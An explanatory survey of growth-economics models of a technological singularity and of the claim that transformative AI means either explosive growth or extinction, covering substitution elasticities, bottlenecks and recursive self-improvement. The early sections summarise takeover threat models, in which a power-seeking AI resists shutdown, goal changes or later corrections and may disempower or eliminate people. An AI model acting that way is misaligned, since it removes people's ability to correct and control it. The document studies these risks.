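# Economic models of technological singularity and the claim that transformative technology is a filter for civilisation

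## The filter claim and the ideas behind it

Growth economics studies what makes an economy's output rise over decades and centuries. In its standard models, people do work that no machine can replace, and output grows by a few per cent a year. Since at least the 1990s, some economists have asked what would happen if machines could do all of that work. In a number of their models, growth speeds up enormously, which they call a technological singularity. Other models add a chance that the same technology wipes humanity out. According to the filter claim, which combines these two ideas, a civilisation that reaches transformative technology either grows many times faster or disappears.

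The economist Jakub Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, gave the claim this form. The arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and so could automate all human work, will be a threshold beyond which human civilisation will "either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish". He expected it within one to four decades. The sentence contains four separate assertions:

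1. There is a threshold, so that the arrival of TAI changes the course of a civilisation at one point and not by small degrees.
2. Civilisations that survive it grow about ten times faster than before.
3. The others go extinct.
4. Nothing lies in between.

Each of these claims could be false while the others hold. If automation advanced slowly for a century and growth rose gradually from 3 to 5 per cent, there would be no threshold and no tenfold acceleration, and the risk of extinction would remain an open question. If TAI arrived and people survived with growth of 6 per cent, the outcome would be intermediate.

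### Growiec's reasons

The case for much faster growth rests on the idea of a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits output because nothing else can replace it. In Growiec's account, the industrial economy needed both machines and human thinking. Machines were plentiful enough, but human thinking was scarce even with technology to assist it, so its growth determined how fast world output grew. Computers have not changed this so far, even though the world's capacity to transmit, store and process data doubles every 2 to 3 years (roughly 26 to 41 per cent a year), while world output doubles every 20 to 30 years (roughly 2.3 to 3.5 per cent a year).

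Growiec attributes the gap to partial automation. If a product needs ten tasks and machines can do nine, the person who does the tenth still limits output. TAI would take over the remaining tasks too, including research and management, and output could then begin to follow the digital rate.

The comparison of doubling times is much older than the filter claim. Robin Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) compared the doubling times of population (70 years), consumption per head (35 years) and computing power (two years). The first two figures imply that total consumption doubles about every 23 years, which is within Growiec's range. Hanson concluded more cautiously that a technology would have to improve almost every form of capital to raise growth across the board, and he doubted that any single one could do so quickly. Cheap computers, for example, do not reduce the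 cost of training professionals who understand both computers and the work to be done. Nearly free electricity would have only a minor effect in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its transport.

TAI by definition meets Hanson's condition for human work. The definition doesn't cover land, energy, raw materials or regulatory approval, which Hanson also listed as possible bottlenecks. The digital doubling time therefore measures how fast one input has grown. Whether output would grow at a similar rate depends on how well the other inputs keep up.

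Growiec draws on philosophy and computer science for his extinction scenario. He takes the thesis of instrumental convergence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that an AI can reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps itself running, gathers resources, uses them efficiently and improves its own abilities. A capable enough AI would therefore resist attempts to switch it off or rewrite its goals, and people would have one try at giving it goals compatible with their own flourishing, a task researchers call alignment. Growiec argues that more computing power does not solve alignment, and that competing developers will probably release TAI before anyone has solved it. He regards extinction as the default outcome and puts the probability of disaster from a misaligned, power-seeking TAI at close to 100 per cent.

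That last figure is a judgement about an argument, not a result from a growth model or data series. The economics alone will not lead someone to predict extinction if they think alignment is tractable or doubt that a misaligned AI must seek power. Growiec acknowledges that his paper discusses in words a set of questions that need quantitative answers.

### Whose survival, and what lies between

The subject of "accelerate or vanish" could be either civilisation or humankind, and Growiec points out later in the same paper that their fates could differ. A misaligned TAI might eliminate people and go on to run a fast-growing economy for its own purposes. World output and human consumption, which have so far moved together, would then diverge. Civilisation would accelerate and humankind would vanish, so both outcomes can occur at once. Acceleration matters for human welfare only if people live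 to share in it. Growiec also allows that humankind might survive only until another filter emerges.

The assertion that no outcome in between is possible is the boldest of the four, and Growiec's later work softens it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrange the possible futures as a tree with four forks. First, TAI either arrives or does not. Second, if it arrives, either it takes over the most important decisions or people keep them. Third, after a takeover, its goals are either misaligned or well aligned with human flourishing. Fourth, an AI whose goals begin well aligned either accepts later corrections to them or resists. In this tree, misalignment and resistance to correction both lead to doom.

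Two branches of this tree end in neither explosive growth nor doom. Without TAI, growth stays close to its present course. With TAI but no takeover, growth rises without exploding, because slow human decisions remain a bottleneck. One illustration gives every fork even odds. Doom then has a probability of about 19 per cent, and survival with explosive growth about 6 per cent. Another 50 per cent belongs to worlds in which TAI does not arrive in the period. These hardly count against the claim, since nobody there has reached the threshold. The remaining 25 per cent belongs to worlds that have TAI but keep people in charge, so half of the worlds with TAI have neither explosive growth nor doom. The even odds are not an estimate, but they show how much the two-outcome picture depends on whether a takeover happens.

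Growiec and Prettner answer that the middle branch would not last. Firms and states that leave decisions to people would lose ground to rivals that hand them to machines, and a large unused opportunity would eventually tempt someone. The argument is serious, but it fails if governments can enforce a lasting limit. Their category of doom includes not only extinction but also permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without control over their future.

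Others had described the future of AI as a choice between two extremes well before 2024. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reports that most writers on AI far beyond human ability expected either the best or the worst imaginable result, and that Bostrom thought intermediate results less likely for such a radical innovation. In Pueyo's own thought experiment, fast growth and deep human loss occur together, with no rebellion by the machines. He supposes that engineers solve the technical side of alignment and that AI then serves firms which compete to grow. Output might keep rising, for instance through online services, while food stays scarce and its price climbs. Most people might gain nothing, and some might not survive. Pueyo does not estimate the probability of this future.

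### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical idea behind "singularity" fits in one equation. Let Y be output, and let its increase per year depend on its present size:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The constant a sets the general speed, and b measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b.

With b = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. At 2 per cent a year, output doubles about every 35 years for as long as the equation holds. If b is above 0, the growth rate rises with output and growth is hyperbolic. b might be positive because, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate and may therefore double faster.

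If output today is Y0 and grows at the rate g0, the solution for b above 0 is

Y(t) = Y0 · (1 − b·g0·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(b·g0) years, and at that moment output is infinite. If g0 is 2 per cent, this takes 50 years with b = 1 and 100 years with b = 0.5. When b = 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the endless series adds up to 50 years.

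| Years from now | Output at a constant 2% | Output with b = 1 | Growth rate with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

Growth can also accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dY/dt = Y·log(Y), whose solution eventually grows faster than any exponential but is always finite. Adding up the time that each further increment of output takes, all the way to infinite output, shows whether an equation has a finite-time singularity. It has one if the total is finite, and in Ord's example the total is infinite.

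### Two meanings of "singularity"

A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation that no economy can have, because production uses energy, materials and time, which are all in finite supply. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the best-known attempt to predict the date of one. In 1960 they fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and got Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the population was still finite when the paper appeared, a month before that date.

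Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects the infinity to happen. The usual view is that the curve describes reality only for a while. He compares it with exponential growth, which often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve because an extra term in the equation, such as one for crowding, is negligible at first but later stops growth. A hyperbola could fail in the same way after describing output well through many orders of magnitude of growth.

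David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, offers two readings of a projection of infinite output. It may indicate a direction, with output increasing greatly without becoming infinite. Or it may be a sign of instability, in which case the economy could also implode if its expansion destroys an essential input such as natural resources. These outcomes resemble Growiec's, but an implosion of output differs from extinction because people could still live in an economy a tenth the size of today's.

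The technological singularity that economists describe is finite. Growiec and Prettner describe a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input, and they associate it with growth at least ten times faster than today. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean world economic growth above 30 per cent a year, which doubles output in under three years.

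The two meanings are distinct, because growth can rise tenfold while output stays finite. On any hyperbolic path, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time to the mathematical singularity has passed. In the table this happens in year 45, when output is only ten times today's. An economy could also jump from 2 per cent growth to 20 per cent and stay there, with b equal to 0 throughout the new period and output never becoming infinite. Growiec and Prettner's main scenario is of this second kind, with growth climbing towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. The filter claim therefore does not require hyperbolic growth, and the impossibility of infinite output does not refute it.

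### Extinction as a yearly risk

To put extinction into the same models, economists use a hazard rate. The extinction hazard rate m(t) is the risk of extinction per year at time t, given survival until then. The probability of surviving from now until time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫m(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

If the hazard m is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−mt). This falls towards zero over time, so any constant hazard above zero makes extinction certain eventually. Even a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a survival probability of e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, over 1,000 years, and a 63 per cent chance of extinction. The expected remaining lifetime is 1/m, which in this case is 1,000 years.

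A civilisation has some chance of surviving for ever if the hazard it faces each year falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and shrinks by 1 per cent of its value every year, it adds up to about 0.1 over all future years, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent.

In these terms, a filter is a short spike in the hazard rate. A hazard of 10 per cent a year that lasts ten years and then drops to zero produces the same 63 per cent chance of extinction as a thousand years at 0.1 per cent, but anyone who survives the ten years is then safe. The filter claim requires the danger to be concentrated in this way around the arrival of TAI. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to doubt that it is. An AI that starts out well aligned may drift out of alignment, or its side effects may build up unnoticed, and the hazard would then stay high long after TAI arrives.

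### Growiec's filter and the Great Filter

The word "filter" was used earlier in the debate about extraterrestrial life. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across space: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity and an explosion of colonisation. Since there is no sign in the sky that anyone has completed all nine, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called whatever makes it improbable the Great Filter.

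Growiec's filter is a single threshold that one civilisation has yet to reach, whereas the Great Filter applies everywhere life might have begun, and most of it may lie behind us, for example in the origin of the first cells. The Great Filter is also much larger. Hanson counts 10^21 stars without a single success. If each star is one attempt, the odds against success must be at least of that order, or twenty-one factors of ten. A 90 per cent chance of extinction at the arrival of TAI would account for one of those factors.

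Failure also means something different in the two cases. A species that stayed on its home planet forever would avoid extinction but would not get through the Great Filter. Machines that destroyed their makers and then colonised the galaxy would get through it, because Hanson counts artificial intelligences among the possible colonists.

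## Growth models in which machines replace all human work

In most growth models, the effect of machines that can do every job depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ per cent more machines per worker. When σ is near zero, production needs people and machines in almost fixed proportions, and when it is infinite, the same number of machines can always replace one worker.

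The standard formula keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs, so economists call it the constant-elasticity (CES) production function. It gives output Y from capital K and labour L, each measured against its level today (marked 0):

Y/Y0 = [α(K/K0)^r + (1−α)(L/L0)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

Here α is the share of income that capital owners receive today. It is about 0.4 in the United States, where labour received an average of 61 per cent of income between 1968 and 2019, according to *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024).

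Suppose labour stays fixed and machines multiply without limit. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the capital term shrinks towards zero and labour limits output, which approaches a ceiling of (1−α)^(1/r) times today's level. If σ is above 1, output has no ceiling, and output per unit of capital never falls below α^(1/r) times today's level.

| σ | Output with unlimited machines (today = 1) | Output per unit of capital in the limit (today = 1) |
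|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.16 |
| infinite | no limit | 0.4 |

Growiec and colleagues note that the usual estimate of σ for capital and labour is about 0.6. At that value, even an infinite number of machines would only a little more than double output. At σ = 1, output can reach any level, but each further machine adds less and growth slows towards zero. Growiec and Prettner state more generally that when σ is at or below 1, long-run growth requires technology that keeps making labour more productive, while above 1 capital accumulation alone can sustain it. They add that a σ only slightly above 1 may not be enough.

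How far above 1 it must be follows from the arithmetic of saving. Capital grows each year by what people invest, less what wears out:

growth rate of capital = s·(Y/K) − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of the capital stock lost to depreciation. If Y/K falls towards zero, as it does in the first three rows of the table, growth must stop. If it settles at a positive level, growth continues only if s times that level exceeds δ.

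### What growth of 25 per cent a year would take

If an economy saves 30 per cent of its output and its capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, annual growth of 25 per cent requires 0.30·(Y/K) − 0.05 = 0.25, so the output–capital ratio Y/K must be 1. A year's output would have to equal the value of all the machines, buildings and vehicles that produced it.

Today's ratio is far lower. Growiec and colleagues found that the physical capital of the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1968 and 2019. At the same rates of saving and depreciation, that growth implies a ratio of (0.028 + 0.05)/0.30, or 0.26, so capital is worth nearly four years of output. Because this ratio is inferred from a growth rate, a direct measurement could differ. The ratio would have to rise almost fourfold, whatever the saving rate, provided that rate stays constant.

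Easy substitution alone would not produce such a rise. In the last row of the table, where σ is infinite, the ratio falls to 0.4 of its present level, or about 0.10. Saving of 30 per cent then adds about 3 per cent to the capital stock each year while 5 per cent wears out, so growth through accumulation stops. A high σ means that machines can replace people, but replacing them may still be expensive. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) defines full automation as the ability of machines to make any unit of output with inputs that now cost less than people earn for their part in making it. For 25 per cent growth, the inputs would have to cost far less than that, since a unit of capital would need to produce about ten times as much as in the table's last row.

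The other route is to save more. At today's ratio, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by 21 per cent a year. People could not live in such an economy because it would leave them nothing to consume, but a misaligned AI that had eliminated them could run one. In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth after a takeover also depends on how much the AI saves.

Depreciation could raise the required ratio of output to capital further. Growiec and colleagues use annual rates from 2.6 per cent for structures to 31.5 per cent for computers, whose rate is high partly because they become obsolete quickly. If the whole capital stock lost value as fast as computers do, growth of 25 per cent a year with a saving rate of 30 per cent would require a ratio of almost 1.9. At a ratio of 1, the capital stock would shrink slightly.

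### The hardware–software model

The division into capital and labour hides a distinction that matters once machines can think. A worker supplies both muscle power and instructions, and so does a robot. Growiec and colleagues therefore divide production into physical action, which they call hardware, and information, which they call software:

Y = F(X, S)

X = ζN + K

S = A(hN + ψχK)

Hardware X is everything that performs physical action. It consists of the physical labour of N workers, each supplying ζ, and physical capital K. Software S is all the instructions that guide the action. Human thinking contributes hN to S, where h is average skill. Digital software contributes ψχK, where χ is the share of capital that consists of computing hardware and ψ measures how well programs perform their tasks. Technological knowledge A multiplies both contributions to S, because people and computers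 can use the same ideas.

Hardware and software are complements (σ below 1) because a better plan cannot fully replace the energy needed to carry it out. Within each group, people and machines can replace each other. Human thinking grows with the number of people, while digital software grows with the number of computers because copying a program onto another machine costs almost nothing.

Growiec and colleagues read economic history as a series of bottlenecks in this equation. Before the Industrial Revolution, hardware consisted of muscles and a nearly fixed amount of land, so output per worker had a ceiling no matter how much people knew. Engines removed that ceiling, and human thinking became the scarce input. This is the textbook industrial economy, with output F(K, AhN), in which output per worker grows in the long run at the same rate as knowledge.

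Full automation removes the human bottleneck as well. As capital accumulates, the terms that contain N become negligible, leaving

Y ≈ F(K, AψχK) = K·F(1, Aψχ)

The second step uses constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. As knowledge grows, software becomes abundant relative to hardware. Because the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, the factor F(1, Aψχ) then approaches a fixed ceiling, c, and output becomes proportional to capital, Y ≈ cK. Growth no longer depends on the number of people or on further ideas, and it continues as long as the saving rate times c exceeds the depreciation rate.

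The constant c is the output–capital ratio in the worked example. The model does not require it to be near 1. The model also leaves out raw materials, energy and data, assuming they are too cheap and abundant to limit production.

Under partial automation, only people can do some of the essential thinking. Software then cannot exceed human thinking by more than a fixed factor γ, and output is roughly F(K, γAhN). This formula has the same form as the one for the industrial economy, so growth again follows the growth of knowledge. More computers raise output for a time but cannot raise its long-run growth rate.

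### Why the last step matters

Partial and full automation can differ greatly even if only one step separates them. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows this with a task made up of two sub-tasks. The sub-tasks are complements, so the task needs both, but machines can replace people within a sub-task.

If machines can do only the first sub-task, adding machines makes the second one scarcer and more valuable. Wages rise, and labour's share of income climbs towards 100 per cent. Output eventually stalls unless the number of workers or their productivity increases. Once machines can do both sub-tasks, they change from complements to people into substitutes for them, labour's share falls towards zero, and growth continues without more people.

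This result supports the claim that transformative AI is a threshold, since the last few steps of automation would matter far more than the many before them. Growiec illustrates this with photography. Kodak automated part of its business and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while fifteen people founded Instagram, which delivers pictures without human help. However, the comparison depends on what counts as part of the task, because Instagram needs phones and networks that people in other industries still make and maintain.

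The American economy has so far behaved like the partial case. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the elasticity between human thinking and digital software is 0.36 for the period 1968–2019, well below 1, and the elasticity between hardware and software is 0.83. Growth in human cognitive work accounts for 42 per cent of the growth in output, and growth in digital software for 28 per cent. When they allowed for changes in what people do within each job, software's contribution rose to 47 per cent, but the elasticity between human thinking and software rose only to 0.39.

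These elasticities are weak evidence. Growiec and colleagues chose values that made the model roughly match average growth, labour's share of income and the extra pay for cognitive work, rather than estimating them from how firms respond to changing prices. They also kept the elasticities constant over the whole period, so the results cannot show whether the elasticity between people and software is rising towards 1. They expect it to pass 1, but base this on philosophical and information-theoretic arguments and the opinions of AI researchers. Without full automation, their model gives growth close to today's, or slower growth if new ideas become harder to find.

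### Would output grow as fast as computing?

Growiec and colleagues derive that output in a fully automated economy grows at the same rate as computing hardware. Their estimate that growth would reach 20 to 30 per cent a year comes from outside the model. It is the figure they give for the historical pace of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

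That range of 20 to 30 per cent fits the figures they quote for communication and storage, but not for computing. They cite Hilbert and López, who found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year from the 1980s, telecommunication capacity by 28 per cent and stored information by 23 per cent. Even a doubling every two years amounts to 41 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner allow for some of this uncertainty by testing rates from 5 to 40 per cent.

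The larger uncertainty is whether output would keep pace with computing at any of these rates. Computing capacity has grown so fast largely because it became cheaper. Growiec and colleagues cite a fall of 53 per cent a year in the cost of a standard computation between 1940 and 2014. Their model counts a chip twice as fast as twice as much capital, so falling computing prices appear as capital accumulation. Buildings, vehicles and power lines have not become cheaper in this way. In the same American data, the price of physical capital rose rapidly between 1968 and 2019.

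In the model, output keeps pace with computing only when computing hardware makes up a constant share of all capital, so that hardware and other capital grow at the same rate. The equations do not determine whether growth in other capital, such as factories and vehicles, speeds up to match computing or growth in computing slows down to match other capital. The 20 to 30 per cent estimate assumes that growth in other capital speeds up.

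Full automation is a reason to expect other capital to accumulate faster. If machines build machines, the cost of a factory no longer includes wages, and a unit of capital can reproduce itself sooner. Whether that would raise the output–capital ratio from about a quarter to 1 depends on engineering and materials, and cannot be inferred from Moore's Law. The estimate is best read as a plausible upper range for an economy in which chips are the only scarce kind of machine. Growiec and colleagues also consider, as a hypothetical, a hardware breakthrough such as quantum computing or fusion power, which could make growth even faster.

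### The bottleneck objection

Many economists doubt that automation will be complete enough for these results to apply. Their objection builds on Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the slow industry's products become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. A country that has made food and clothing very cheap, for instance, spends more of its income on health care and education. The growth rate of the whole economy then gradually moves towards that of its slowest essential part.

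Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. If tasks are complements, the automated ones become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, so the tasks still done by people determine how fast it grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the model still permits explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Both sides therefore accept that full automation could cause explosive growth, but they disagree about whether and how quickly it will happen.

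In William Nordhaus's theory, which has a similar structure, growth can accelerate if consumers shift their spending towards the products of computing as these get cheaper, or if firms can replace labour with capital so easily that σ exceeds 1. If neither happens, the fast-improving part of the economy becomes a smaller share of the whole, a pattern his empirical tests could detect.

Automation can advance indefinitely without growth accelerating. In the model of Jones and Liu (2022), machines get better at tasks they already do and also take over new ones. With σ below 1, improvement at existing tasks lowers capital's share of income, because automated tasks get cheaper faster than their use expands. Automating new tasks raises that share. The two effects can balance, and growth then stays constant even though all the technical progress is in machines.

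Jones and Tonetti quantify the objection. In their model, output requires many complementary tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve much faster than people do. In the American data, the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity (output for given amounts of capital and labour) up to 2023.

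They then simulated the future, including the automation of research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 per cent or more in every scenario, but the acceleration is very slow. Output is 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above by 2060. This is an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year in the first twenty years and about 0.7 in the next twenty.

The scenarios follow almost the same path for the first 75 years but end very differently. One leads to full automation and infinite income at a finite date. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. If the simulation is right, full automation may come without any sudden threshold, and several generations could live in the intermediate state that the filter claim excludes.

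The simulation has two large weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary, and they got the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT. More importantly, they calibrated the pace of automation to the past. An AI that learned to do all the remaining tasks within a decade would break that pattern, and the filter claim predicts such a break.

Daron Acemoglu's much-cited estimate covers an even shorter period, the next decade. He calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, or under 1 per cent in total. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The sevenfold difference shows how sensitive these calculations are to their inputs, but neither figure is close to a tenfold acceleration. Growiec and Prettner treat Acemoglu's estimate as a forecast for narrow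 AI in a world where transformative AI has not arrived. On that reading, someone who expects full automation in 2045 could accept it.

### Replies to the objection

Some defenders of the growth argument reject the idea that there will always be work left for people. In models by Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks keep appearing and people do them first, which protects the demand for labour. Growiec answers that these models assume machines cannot do the new tasks from the start, whereas transformative AI could. This follows from the definition of transformative AI, but it doesn't show that such an AI is possible or how soon it might arrive.

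Another reply is that growth could be very fast even if bottlenecks remain. Suppose production needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, each occupying a tenth of the workforce. If machines take over nine of them at negligible cost, all the workers can move to the tenth, and output rises tenfold. Over a decade, that is about 25 per cent growth a year. Automating 99 tasks out of 100 would raise output a hundredfold, which would sustain the same rate for two decades. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the last task.

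*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* develops this argument using Tom Davidson's 2023 growth model, in which larger AI training runs automate more and more tasks. The post caps the share of tasks that AI can ever do and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is a strong reply to the objection, because it shows that a bottleneck limits how far output can rise but not necessarily how fast. The ten-task example, however, assumes that the machines are almost free. If the economy has to build them out of its savings, it still needs a high output–capital ratio while the boom lasts. The filter claim allows only two outcomes, and a boom that ends with people alive and still at work would fall between them.

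Barnett argued in 2025 that AI could raise output enormously by doing jobs that people can do remotely, if remote and non-remote work can easily replace each other. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that an elasticity measured across today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Video calls may replace half of business trips without much loss, for example, but they cannot replace the work of repairing a roof. The value of 0.36 from the American data calls for the same caution as evidence for a bottleneck, because it describes decades when software could do only a small part of human thinking.

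Growiec and Prettner cite a result from Growiec's earlier work that fully automating either production or research would be enough for a tenfold acceleration. If machines did all the research, the productivity of people still working in production could grow faster than human researchers have ever made it grow.

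## Growth models in which machines do the research

Not everyone accepts that automating research alone would produce a tenfold acceleration. In a review of growth theory for the case in which AI can do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. They think automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. The effect of automating research depends heavily on whether existing technology makes further progress easier or harder.

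### The idea production function

Growth models treat research as an industry whose product is new technology. Paul Romer built this idea into growth theory in 1990, and Charles Jones revised it in 1995. Jones's equation, an idea production function, is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort (for instance, the number of researchers) and δ scales how productive that effort is. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, which is at most 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

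Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β). In Romer's version λ is 1 and β is 0, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a steady rate. If β is above 0, the same researchers produce slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires research effort that itself keeps growing, and

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β therefore counts how many doublings of technology one doubling of research effort buys in the long run.

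The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

That finding is compatible with a high λ/β. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same forty-odd years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of density, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

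### When AI supplies the research effort

Better chips did not create more chip designers. With AI researchers this changes, because they are programs. If a discovery halves the computing power that each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Let C be the computing power available for research, and let A now be the efficiency of the AI software. Research effort is then R = C·A. Ord traces this step back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1985, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on it. Substituting C·A for R gives

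dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

g = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Progress now has two opposite effects on further progress. It enlarges the research workforce, which adds λ to the exponent of A, and it uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. If computing power stays constant, this is the hyperbolic equation from the first section with b = λ−β, and there are three cases:

- With λ above β, growth explodes, and A reaches infinity after 1/((λ−β)·g0) years, where g0 is the growth rate at the start.
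- With λ equal to β, growth is exponential and stays at g0.
- With λ below β, growth fades. After t years its rate is g0/(1 + (β−λ)·g0·t), which falls towards zero although A keeps rising.

If λ−β is 0.2 and the efficiency of AI software initially grows by 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the explosion comes after 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 years. The table compares this path with the other two cases.

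| Years | A with λ−β = 0.2 | Growth rate | A with λ = β | A with λ−β = −0.2 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 63% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 12 | 7.6 | 33% |
| 9 | 100,000 | 500% | 90 | 25 | 26% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 148 | 32 | 25% |

Whether growth explodes depends on the ratio λ/β, but how long the explosion takes depends on the difference λ − β, so an estimate of the ratio alone is not enough to date it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the explosion takes ten years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the explosion takes twenty years.

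Some early models predicted a singularity very soon because they left out diminishing returns. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and supposes that human engineers are initially 100 times better than AI. AI catches up after about ten years. It then does its own engineering, and its speed becomes infinite 2.2 years later. This model corresponds to λ−β = 1. If λ−β were 0.2 and the starting speed were the same, the last stage would take almost eleven years.

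In the fading case, technology can keep improving as long as computing power keeps growing. Its growth rate settles at λ/(β−λ) times that of computing power. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, technology grows twice as fast as computing power. Software progress could therefore be very rapid without an explosion.

### Estimates of the return to research

To estimate λ/β, researchers usually divide the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the past growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, λ/β is above 1 and, according to the research institute Epoch AI, the conventional model predicts an explosion.

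Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the available figures. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort has tripled each year. They take the same figure for algorithmic efficiency, which gives a λ/β of exactly 1, on the border between fading and explosion. Other estimates of efficiency in their collection lead to very different ratios if effort tripled each year:

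| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining (the first stage, mostly on text) of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

If effort had only doubled each year, every ratio would be about 1.6 times higher. The division is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate, and that rate would change once AI began to speed up research. Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from better training data, which more research effort might not supply at the same rate.

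Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reads the evidence more favourably and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate AI progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions such inferences because research often proceeds in sequence, so adding a million AI researchers within a year may achieve less than spreading the same amount of work over decades. λ would then be lower for a sudden increase in effort than for the gradual increase recorded in the data.

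An estimate of λ/β above 1 implies an explosion only if AI does all the research. For partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three factors:

(λ/β) × (rise in research effort as AI becomes more capable) × (rise in capability as algorithms become more efficient) > 1

Under full automation in the simple model, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so the last two factors multiply to 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and set λ/β at 1. One extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for progress to accelerate by itself. Their rough estimate of the gain per point in recent years is 9 per cent, and they think it is rising.

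The choice between two published estimates of past progress can reverse this conclusion. With the λ/β of 2.1 from the last row of the table, the required gain per point would drop to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, however, because it is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

### Experiments and the people who remain

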